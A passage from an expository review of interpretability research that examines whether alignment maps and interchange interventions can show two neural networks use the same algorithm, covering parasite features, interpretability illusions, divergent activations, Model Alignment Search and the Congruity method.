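One reply accepts that, with unrestricted maps, every network that meets the assumptions implements every program for its task. Philosophers have debated similar claims for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the theorem holds even when the definition requires matching causal structure.

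The paper still keeps the permissive definition because the control is real. A researcher who has the map between the trace network and model B can change Q at will and get the total that B predicts. But, as with the pair-matching circuit, the paper doesn't count every such match as a good explanation, because a good explanation should also help in new cases.

This use of "implement" seems reasonable, but it requires giving up premise 3 of the argument from two scores to one verdict, that a network with a high IIA solves the task by the method the model describes. If every accurate network implements every program for the task, two networks that implement the same program need not share anything beyond accuracy. Any justification for the comparison must therefore come from the further requirement.

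### Testing the maps on new cases

Sutter and colleagues also think that generalisation should play a central role, and one of their experiments supports this. In the main language-model test, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the two sets used different names, they could no longer match the untrained 410-million-parameter model to the program, even with complex maps. The trained model still matched the program perfectly with a RevNet map and reasonably well with a linear one.

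So a harder test can separate a trained network from an untrained one. "Unseen inputs" is also too vague a standard, because the untrained model's map had passed a test on unseen sentences. A researcher has to decide which differences between training and test should matter, such as new names or new sentence patterns.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* predicts that a match will carry over to new cases only if the variables are native to the way the system works. It cites Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would do on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison that switches to another currency. The paper also says that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks. That is true of the program that stores the first object, but the maps were learnable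 in most of their experiments.

There is less evidence about two accurate networks. Sutter and colleagues didn't repeat the And-Or comparison with new kinds of inputs, so it is unclear whether the false matches in the table would still occur on such inputs.

The trace network suggests that some could. The lookup table for model B is useless for any input missing from it, but a short rule can replace it. The rule keeps the first neuron unchanged and adds the y encoded there to the second neuron, which then holds y + z. On (1,2,3), the first neuron holds 3.01, which encodes x = 1 and y = 2, and the second becomes 5. If the source is (4,5,7), the swap replaces this 5 with 12. Undoing the map subtracts the base's y again, which leaves 3.01 and 10, and the network outputs 13, as B predicts.

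This rule is a single step of the kind used in a RevNet, and it works for all digits, including held-out ones. Yet the network normally rounds away the trace of x. Generalisation rules out maps that merely memorise, but a map that generalises can still follow a rule that the network doesn't use.

### Reporting the complexity of the map

Another reply is to treat the map's complexity as part of the result by reporting IIA for each of several map classes, from whole neurons to deep RevNets. The trace network matches model A with no map, but matching it to model B requires a function sensitive to differences of 0.01 in a neuron. That contrast is a good reason to prefer A as a description of the network.

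The Pythia results show a similar pattern. The 410-million-parameter model begins to do the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gives a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training. A four-layer one does almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reach a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps come close only when the model is fully trained. Together, these scores distinguish the trained model from the untrained one.

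Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity in the alignment map a given gain in IIA justifies. If one network scores 95% with a linear map and another scores 99% with a two-layer RevNet, it isn't obvious whether the two networks match.

The complexity of an alignment map depends on both which program a network runs and how it stores the program's variables, and a comparison should keep these separate. As networks were trained in the ordinary way on the three-pair task, the linear score for And-Or-And in the last two layers rose and then fell, while the RevNet score stayed close to perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the networks may have kept the same program but started storing its variables non-linearly. If so, someone who used map complexity to compare the networks at two stages of training would mistake a change in storage for a change in program.

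Even the complexity a map needs is hard to measure, because a search may fail only because the fitting stopped too soon. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the error stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps of fitting and then suddenly dropped. In one of five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found no good map even though the model had learned the task. They attribute this to the fitting, which they had not tuned extensively.

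### A broader defence, and a narrower map class

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the whole field and doesn't discuss alignment maps, but does consider the sceptical view that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to be useful. This concern applies when a simple program fits a network only through an eight-layer RevNet, since the map may be harder to understand than the behaviour it was meant to explain. Potts answers that people built these networks, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. That is a reason to look for better methods, but not to trust a particular score.

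Potts also favours methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. This suggests that a practical test is to find a change that improves the first network, carry it over to the second through the shared model's variables, and see whether the second improves too. Success would be useful whether or not the networks share a method. It would be stronger evidence of a shared method if the change also helped on tasks not used to fit the maps.

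Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to choose the type of map case by case, and to use linear maps when they have reason to think the relevant variables are stored linearly. Linear maps would have given the right verdict in the And-Or comparison, but they are not a general solution, because *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports false matches with linear maps too.

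## Do linear alignment maps remove the problem?

A linear map cannot hold a lookup table, so allowing only linear maps blocks the construction behind the theorem for unrestricted maps, but it does not block every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network. One direction only separates two kinds of input, while the other changes the output when a researcher moves the activations along it. Together they look like a variable that the network computes and then uses. The paper calls this false variable a parasite feature.

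### An unused neuron that seems to control a verb

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". One direction in some layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron to that layer whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no connections to later layers, so the new model always has the same outputs as the old one.

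A researcher then tests a program that no competent English model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In one example, the base is "the man next to the counter" and the source is "the woman next to the counter". Both subjects are singular, so they have the same value on the number direction, say −0.6. A value above 0 gives a plural verb. The gender neuron is −1 for the base and 1 for the source. The researcher swaps one coordinate, which lies at 45 degrees between the gender neuron and the number direction. This raises both of the base's values by half the gender difference, so gender goes from −1 to 0 and number goes from −0.6 to 0.4. The model now writes "are", as the program predicts, although it doesn't use gender to choose verbs.

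An ordinary accuracy check would expose this program, because the model writes "the woman is" where the program requires "are". A parasite feature is harder to notice when the program gives the right answers.

### What the map needs

When a researcher swaps one coordinate of a linear map, the new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the first row of the map's matrix and $w$ is the first column of its inverse. The vector $r$ determines which difference between source and base counts, and $w$ determines where the activations move as a result. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same vector, so the example needed a compromise between the two directions. In other linear maps they can differ, as long as $r \cdot w = 1$. The map can then use the gender neuron for $r$, and the gender neuron plus any multiple of the number direction for $w$. A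 large multiple turns a small difference in gender into a large change in number.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three conditions.

1. Pushing the activations far enough one way along some direction always gives one output, and pushing them far enough the other way gives the other output.
2. Along a second direction, not parallel to the first, the two kinds of input lie on opposite sides of a gap.
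3. Inputs of the same kind lie close together along the second direction, compared with the gap. A single multiple must carry every swap between different kinds across the output boundary, without carrying any swap within one kind across it.

The proof shows only that swaps within one kind leave the answer unchanged, so it also relies on the network answering ordinary inputs as the program does. The conditions do not require the network itself to connect the two directions.

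Rotations need stricter conditions because they cannot amplify activations. The gap between the two kinds of input must already be large compared with the activations along the steering direction, and inputs of one kind must vary little along both directions. If the gender neuron had values of only −0.5 and +0.5, the 45-degree swap would raise number from −0.6 to −0.1, and the verb would stay singular. A linear map with a larger multiple would still make the verb plural.

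### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

To test whether this happens in trained models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation vector, then applies an invertible linear transformation to only two of the rotated coordinates. The researchers swapped one of those two coordinates.

They first tried the gender program on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters and no added neuron. They fitted the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others. Many verbs can correctly follow a subject, so they measured how much each swap changed the odds of a plural verb against a singular one. The new maps gave gender strong control over the verb, more than rotations did.

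The extra linear step was not always necessary. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 with the linear step and by about 8 with a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, it multiplied them by about 12 with the linear step and 13 with a rotation alone. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may be finding parasite features in GPT-2 medium, but they do not settle the question.

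Their second task was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, and here the program was plausible. The program, taken from a public benchmark for interpretability methods, adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and carries a one if the ones digits add up to more than nine. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11, so putting the second problem's carry into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The model gets over 99% of these sums right, but earlier researchers had failed to find the carry variable with rotations.

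With the linear step added, the match looked very good. Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. They then repeated the search for programs in which the carry changes the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, instead of 10. All nine searches reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition uses the carry to add 7, so a high score for adding 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable. The match for 10 could still be true even though the other nine are false, and the researchers ran two further checks.

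### Looking at the plane, and deleting it

In the first check, Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen problems to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map found, and recorded how the model's answer changed. If the plane held a carry that the model used, moving a problem without a carry to where the carry problems lie should add 10 to the answer. But both groups of problems lay in a region where the answer did not change. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the researchers moved a problem out of that region, at right angles to the line between the two groups. The plot for gender and verb number had the same pattern.

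For comparison, they fitted the same kind of map to actual grammatical number agreement, where singular subjects take singular verbs. There, each group of sentences lay in the region that produced its own kind of verb.

The position of the ordinary inputs in the plot is better evidence than the right angle between the two directions. The linear step can change angles, so directions that are perpendicular in the plot need not be perpendicular in the network. Sutter and colleagues also say that the two directions of a parasite feature can meet at other angles, and that they have no exact definition of causal independence between directions. The check is easy to read in two dimensions, but a researcher who needs 100 coordinates for one variable cannot plot them this way.

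Their second check was to delete the plane from the activations and let the model finish its sum.

| What the researchers deleted | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane that the map found | 98.8% |
| A random plane (average of ten trials) | 99.12% |

Deleting the plane hardly affected addition, so the model did not seem to rely on it. But Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for a deleted part, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the part was unused. The model might also store a real carry variable elsewhere in a non-linear form. They could not use this check on the gender program because the model does not follow that program, so there was no performance on it that a deletion could reduce.

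### Two networks that seem to share a carry

Suppose one network computes a carry and uses it. A second network adds by some other method, but happens to have one direction that separates problems with a carry from those without, and another that shifts its answer by 10. If both networks meet the theorem's conditions, a researcher can fit a linear map to each so that both match the same addition program. A researcher following the five-step procedure would then conclude that the networks add in the same way. This is an inference from the result, since Sutter and colleagues did not compare two such networks.

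Erasing the carry in the first network could make it answer 81 to 27 + 64. Someone who relied on the verdict of equivalence and expected the same deletion to cause the same error in the second network would be wrong, because the second network never used those coordinates.

Restricting both maps to rotations would distinguish the two networks only if the first stores its carry linearly and the second does not meet the stricter conditions. The search could also find a parasite feature in the first network instead of the real carry, so a researcher would have to run the checks on both networks.

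### An earlier dispute over illusions

Researchers were already arguing about a special case of this problem in 2023. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" made from two directions. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers. The other is a dormant direction, which would affect the output if it changed but stays almost constant on ordinary inputs.

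They illustrated it with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons with values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first neuron is disconnected, and the second, at 0, is dormant. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping the coordinate along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the swap succeeds without changing the third neuron, which normally carries the signal.

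Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the MLP and once in the residual stream of the same layer. The MLP is a block with 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on anything later. The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output. Their score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that a swap removes, and a score above 100% means the preference reverses on average.

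| Where DAS found the direction | Swap the direction | Swap it without its ignored part | Swap all activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore. Swapping the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They also found a stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, removing the part that the name-copying attention heads ignore made little difference, and further tests suggested that this direction was real. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every update at that position has to pass through it.

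Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that ordinary activations vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction may also contain an ignored part. Their example was the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. By their calculation, removing its ignored part cuts the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the neuron's direction.

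This example depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the remaining part to unit length, which a swap along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 again and the third neuron passes the test. But the illusory direction also passes, because the output of this tiny network depends on only one direction and both swaps reduce to it. The copying network therefore supports neither side's view of the test.

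Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard the search that found the MLP direction as a failure, because swapping along that direction changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, while the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Under the five-step procedure, 4% would not count as a match. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the direction still matters because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, and three parts like this one would together reverse it. In another experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues had fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction probably would not work for any other fact.

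Neither objection applies to the carry experiment, which had a high score on 1,000 new pairs. Parasite features also don't need a disconnected or dormant direction, since the network can use both directions for different purposes. Even if an ignored part of a direction is harmless, as Wu and colleagues say, that doesn't make gender a cause of verb number.

### When a part does more than the whole

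In the MLP, swapping one direction had a much larger effect than swapping everything, and the same happens with the added gender neuron. If a researcher swaps both the gender neuron and the number direction from "the woman" into "the man", the verb stays singular, because both subjects are singular. Swapping only the coordinate halfway between the gender and number directions makes the verb plural. Swapping only the coordinate perpendicular to that one pushes number the opposite way, from −0.6 to −1.6, so the two effects cancel when both coordinates are swapped.

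In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that this is general. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output the opposite way. The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours such parts. In one example, intervening on a direction that DAS found just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to reproduce the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

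Comparing the effect of swapping a part with that of swapping the whole takes little extra compute, because swapping the whole requires no training. But the comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction belongs to the variable. Swapping the residual-stream direction of Makelov and colleagues also has a larger effect than swapping the whole (140.7% versus 123.6%), and they had good reasons to accept that direction. IIA can miss such a difference because an answer that has already changed cannot change further. The comparison also needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. In the addition task, swapping all the activations at the last token could bring in the source's entire answer, not just its carry.

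### Activations outside their normal range

A swap can also succeed by putting the network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Some swap will take the activations outside their normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured such departures in trained models for DAS and two other common methods.

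Many departures from normal activations are harmless. If later layers depend only on whether a coordinate is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to 3 has no effect on the output, even if 3 never normally occurs with the other values. The harmful departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

The researchers built a small example with three hidden neurons, in which the network outputs class A if any of them is active. Ordinary inputs of class A activate the first or second neuron, and no ordinary input activates the third. The researchers took two inputs of class B and added the average difference between the classes to each. Both changed to class A, as intended, one through the first neuron and the other only through the third. A count of successes would not distinguish the two cases.

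Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control a network may not care how a swap works, but a claim that two networks normally use the same method requires each swap to work through the normal method. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by training the map to keep swapped activations close to the average of real activations with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, this lowered a measure of distance from the normal range (from 0.032 to 0.007) without reducing IIA, and the maps worked better on new classes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

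Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested checks for detecting when a successful intervention depends on a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. They scored each check by how often it rated a success that needed a planted pathway as more suspicious than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

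The distance between the altered activations and the nearest normal ones was a poor check. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the real ones were. A better check forces every later neuron it covers back into the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. When each neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better on some models and tasks but remained near chance on others.

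When the planted pathways were easy to detect, DAS tended to find them. On the "he" or "she" task, between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on a planted pathway. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception came when they barred DAS from the directions in Qwen2.5-7B most likely to hold the real variable. About 30% of its remaining successes on verb number then showed signs of a hidden pathway.

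These low rates are reassuring only about pathways the check can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught at least 80% of the false successes that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that didn't. Parasite features may well be among the cases it misses, because the direction that steers the output can be one the network uses for other inputs. Sutter and colleagues note that the altered activations may then fall in a region the network normally produces, though not for the input it is processing.

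## Can the two networks be compared with each other directly?

In the five-step procedure, only the shared model's predictions connect the two networks. Two newer methods compare the networks directly. Model Alignment Search, by Grant, moves activations from one network into the other and checks whether the second network then behaves as it should. Sun and Toneva instead compare the networks' activations statistically, without proposing a program.

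### Moving a value from one network into the other

An ordinary interchange intervention runs the base and the source through the same network. A cross-network interchange runs the base through one network and the source through the other. Let $h_b$ be network 1's activations on the base, $g_s$ network 2's activations on the source, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the two alignment maps. Network 1 then finishes its computation from

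$$h_{\text{new}} = R_1^{-1}\big((I - \Pi_k)\,R_1 h_b + \Pi_k\,R_2\,g_s\big).$$

The procedure re-expresses each network's activations with that network's own map, takes $k$ coordinates from network 2 and the rest from network 1, and then undoes network 1's map. The networks can have different widths because only the $k$ coordinates move between them. Grant's maps are rotations, each multiplied by a single scaling factor.

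In Grant's main test case, a network must give as many responses as it has seen items. Suppose one network has seen two items and another has seen five. If the researcher copies the count from the second network into the first and then gives the trigger to respond, the first network should produce five responses. That expected number comes from a program with a variable for the count, so the method still relies on a high-level model.

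With two networks, there are four directions to test: from each network to the other and from each network to itself. Grant trains both maps on all four directions at once and reports the lowest IIA, because the average could be good even if transfer between the networks works only one way.

### The difference from model stitching

Model stitching is an older way of passing activations between networks. A researcher trains a function that turns one network's activations at some layer into activations for the other network, which then finishes the computation. When the outputs are right, researchers have often concluded that the two networks are similar.

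Grant objects that the function can draw on information that the source network doesn't use. Suppose the left-sum network has an extra neuron that holds the finished total, but its later layers ignore this neuron. The function can read the total from that neuron and write it into the second network in whatever form that network needs. The stitched pair then adds correctly, but it relies on a neuron that the left-sum network doesn't use to add.

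Training in all four directions makes it harder for a map to succeed by relying on the extra neuron. Swapping that neuron within the left-sum network does not change the network's output, so a map that relied on it alone would fail there. A coordinate that mixes an ignored neuron with an active direction could still pass, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. Grant acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to remove activity that has no function.

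Stitching also replaces all of the second network's activations at the chosen layer, so it needs only one workable state for each answer. A cross-network interchange replaces only some of the coordinates, and the inserted value has to work alongside the rest. In Grant's comparison of GRUs trained on the same counting task, stitching was nearly perfect even when it passed on only two numbers. Model Alignment Search and DAS each needed about four.

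Stitching also needs a separate function for each ordered pair of networks, so comparing ten networks takes 90 functions, while Model Alignment Search needs only ten maps, one per network.

### What a transfer adds to two exact matches

If two networks both match model A exactly, some translation can transfer P, the sum x + y, from either network to the other. P has only 19 possible values, so a researcher can list the activations that each network uses for each value and translate by looking them up. The separate-digit network has several patterns for a value such as 9 (4 and 5, or 3 and 6), but any of them works because they all have the same effect on the output. A cross-network test is informative because it restricts the translation and so tests whether the two networks store P in similar ways.

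For example, an invented squared-sum network has a hidden layer that holds (x + y)² and z, and its next layer takes the square root of the first neuron and adds z. It matches model A exactly and performs the same additions in the same order as the left-sum network. With (1,2,3) as the base and (4,5,7) as the source, transferring P without scaling gives these results.

| From | Into | Number moved | Output | Model A's prediction |
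|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-sum | Left-sum | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 |
| Squared-sum | Squared-sum | 81 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 |
| Left-sum | Squared-sum | 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 12 |
| Squared-sum | Left-sum | 81 | 81 + 3 = 84 | 12 |

No linear map works for every value. Multiplying by 9 before the value enters the squared-sum network would correct the result for this pair of inputs, but it would also turn a P of 4 into 36, whose square root is 6 rather than 4. A map that squares its input would work, but a non-linear map may perform part of the network's computation itself.

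A transfer can also work perfectly despite a real difference between the networks. The separate-digit network never computes x + y at its hidden layer, but a rotation can turn its neurons for x and y into one coordinate for their sum and another for their difference. If a researcher runs this network on (1,2,3) and inserts 9 from the left-sum network into the sum coordinate, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. The transfer also works in the opposite direction, as do the swaps within each network. To expose the difference, the researcher would have to think of model B and try transferring y + z.

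### Numbers in networks trained on different tasks

Grant's central experiment compares GRUs trained on variations of the counting task. In the Modulo task, the correct number of responses is the remainder after dividing the number of items by 4. In the Rounding task, it is the number of items rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant used DAS to match the networks for these two tasks and for ordinary counting to programs with a single number variable.

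The numbers transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks than these matches would allow if all the networks represented numbers in the same way. Stitching scored higher, and Grant thinks this may be because stitching can use information that doesn't affect behaviour.

Grant concludes that the number representations differ. It is harder to say whether the algorithms differ, partly because the networks did not all match the same program. Each task has its own definition of the count. In ordinary counting, it is the number of items minus the number of responses so far, while in the Modulo task it switches at the trigger to a remainder minus the responses.

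A Modulo network also doesn't need the full count. It should behave the same after six items as after two, whatever comes next, so it can store just the remainder. Such a network would pass a DAS test for the full count, because inserting a 6 and inserting a 2 should have the same effect. But if that remainder were transferred to a counting network, it would not indicate whether to respond two times or six. If the Modulo network did store only the remainder, the two networks differ in what they compute and not just in how they store it.

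That explanation doesn't work for the Rounding task. Three items and four items both require three responses, but after one more item the right answers are three and six. A Rounding network therefore has to keep every count distinct until the trigger, so it has the information that a counting network needs. Poor transfer is compatible with two possibilities. The Rounding network might store the same number in a different code, or it might keep the nearest multiple of 3 and the remainder as separate quantities, which many people would call a different algorithm.

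Reporting only the worst direction's score guards against false matches, but scores for each direction would help to show whether the Modulo network has discarded the full count or the two networks only use different codes. If the Modulo network has discarded the count, no map can recover it, so transfers out of that network must fail even with non-linear maps. Transfers into it could still succeed, because a non-linear map can turn a count into a remainder. If the networks only use different codes, non-linear maps should work in both directions.

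Grant also compared a counting GRU with GRUs trained on arithmetic. The arithmetic networks read a list of additions and subtractions and must give the running total after each one, as in 3 + 4 = 7, + 11 = 18. They must also track how many operations remain in order to stop at the right point. The number of remaining operations transferred well to and from the counting network's count, but the running total did not.

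Part of the gap came from the range of the numbers, since there are at most ten remaining operations but the running total goes up to 20. When Grant used only totals from 1 to 10, transfer improved a lot but still fell short of the result for remaining operations. The gap that remained fits the hypothesis that the networks represent a number differently when counting down than when doing arithmetic. It is better evidence than the comparison between tasks because both variables come from the same arithmetic networks, so a general incompatibility between the networks can't explain it.

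### Where the researcher makes the transfer

Grant found that transfers between the embeddings of GRUs, LSTMs and transformers trained on ordinary counting all had an IIA above 0.99. Yet Grant and colleagues had shown that the recurrent networks keep a running count, while the transformers recompute the answer at every step. An embedding represents a single token, so the transfers show that each token contributes the same thing in each network, but the networks can still combine those contributions differently.

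At the transformers' hidden layer, by contrast, transfers between two transformers had a low IIA even though the networks differed only in their random seed. This is probably because these networks don't store a count at the latest token, so there is nothing useful to transfer. Both may well solve the task the same way, by recomputing the answer. For such cases, Grant proposes replacing activations at every position up to a chosen point instead of at just one.

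Grant also compared these networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which involves no interventions. RSA measures how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then checks whether the other network has the same pattern of similarities. For two GRUs trained on ordinary counting, the RSA score was low at the embeddings, even though transfers succeeded there. Grant attributes this partly to the use of rank correlations, since an ordinary correlation was close to its maximum. For the transformers' hidden layer, the RSA score was higher than expected from the transfer results. Grant treats this as a possible overestimate, but if the two transformers do use the same method, the RSA score was closer to the truth than the transfer results were.

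Model Alignment Search can also be used without a named variable. Grant fine-tuned small language models on toxic or non-toxic text and transferred activations between them. The label for each transfer was the text the source model wrote, so no program was involved. Grant reports that this can reveal toxicity in the fine-tuned models. Another variant is for when a researcher can record from one network but not intervene on it, as is common with brains. It adds a training objective that pulls the transferred coordinates towards recorded activations with the right values. In a trial with two GRUs, it recovered more of the full method's performance than a map fitted to the recordings alone did.

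### Equivalence without a program

Sun and Toneva define two high-level models, which they call interpretations, as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Models A and B are not equivalent by this definition, because the left-sum network implements only A, although the separate-digit network implements both. Since the definition considers all networks that implement each model, one network that happens to fit several models is not enough to show that they are equivalent.

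Nobody can list every network that implements a program, especially when the program is unknown, so Sun and Toneva's algorithm, Congruity, samples them. It alters parts of each network that don't affect the network's output, and treats the altered networks as further implementations of whatever program the original runs.

1. For each network, the researcher identifies components, such as attention heads, that can be removed without changing its behaviour on the task.
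2. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering those components, for example by replacing their outputs with the outputs they have on another input.
3. The researcher runs the variants on the same inputs and records their activations. The distance between two variants is the error that remains when the best linear map predicts one set of activations from the other, in whichever direction is worse.
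4. The researcher takes two variants of network 1 and one variant of network 2, and checks whether the first variant is closer to its sibling than to the variant of network 2. A second check starts from a variant of network 2.
5. After many repetitions, let $p$ be the share of checks in which the sibling was closer. The congruity is $1 - |2p - 1|$.

If variants of the two networks are indistinguishable, the sibling is closer half the time and the congruity is 1. If the sibling is always closer, the congruity is 0. A score of 0.5 means the sibling was closer in either 75% or 25% of checks.

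Congruity uses variants to keep irrelevant differences from counting. In the earlier example, two copies of the left-sum network each have an extra neuron that the network ignores. This neuron records whether x is even in one copy and whether x is greater than 4 in the other. A plain comparison of activations would find the copies different. Congruity scrambles the ignored neuron, so two variants of one copy differ from each other about as much as they differ from variants of the other.

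However, the congruity depends on the amount of scrambling. If the researcher finds nothing to alter in either network, each network's variants are all identical, and the sibling is always at least as close as the other network. The algorithm counts ties in favour of the sibling, so the congruity is 0 even if the two networks run the same program and have the same activations.

Averaging the two kinds of check can also produce a false match. Suppose the variants of network 1 are almost identical, while each variant of network 2 is at a distance of 1 from network 1 and 1.4 from the other variants of network 2. These distances are typical when points scatter around a centre in many dimensions. The sibling is then always closer in checks that start from network 1 and never closer in checks that start from network 2, so $p$ is 50% and the congruity is a perfect 1, even though the two groups are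 easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately, or reporting the worse of the two, would prevent this.

### Six programs and two families of language model

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list and then check the result in different ways, such as by testing whether the sorted numbers alternate between odd and even. The other two look for duplicates by counting, for instance by replacing each number with how many others in the list are smaller.

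Sun and Toneva turned each program into a transformer and trained 100 further networks to match it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. Networks that ran the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks running different sorting programs, and 0.01 between those running sorting programs and those running counting programs. A congruity of 0.43 means that the sibling was closer in about 79% of the checks, and 0.01 means that it was closer in almost all of them. Sun and Toneva suggest that congruity could serve as a graded measure, since programs that share a sorting step have more in common than programs that don't.

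This shows that Congruity can distinguish between programs that give the same answers, in networks of very different sizes. But this evidence depends on the shared-model test that Congruity might replace. Sun and Toneva trained each of the 100 networks to match its program under interchange interventions, so "same program" here means passing that test. All 100 also had the same transformer as their target, so some of their similarity could come from copying its layout, which networks trained separately on the task would not be expected to do.

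The second test used pretrained language models: GPT-2 small and medium, and several Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was again to name the person who receives an object. Earlier researchers had found that the two GPT-2 models use the same circuit for this task, and that the Pythia models share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside its circuit, and compared their activations on 200 sentences.

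| Comparison | Average congruity | Sibling closer in about |
|---|---|---|
| Within one family | 0.92 | 54% of checks |
| Within the other family | 0.73 | 64% of checks |
| Between GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 | 94% of checks |

These averages agree with the earlier findings about circuits. The high scores within families are striking because one might expect a separately trained model to be much less similar to the original than a lightly altered copy is. Sun and Toneva conclude that one could learn how Pythia-2.8b does this task by studying Pythia-160M.

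But models within a family also share their basic design and much of their training, and either could make their activations similar. In this experiment, every pair with the same circuit also came from the same family, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. A better test would compare models from different families that use the same circuit, or models from one family that use different circuits. Contrary to the pattern, congruity was also raised in two pairs from different families: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the heads that copy the name may be similar.

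In a third experiment, the researchers compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks: predicting the next word of ordinary text and identifying parts of speech. The congruity was 0.48 across all next tokens. As they had expected, it was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, because predicting these depends heavily on grammar. The baseline is hard to interpret because these two different tasks scored 0.48, while two sorting programs for the same task scored 0.43 on average.

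### Interpretive compression and the two bounds

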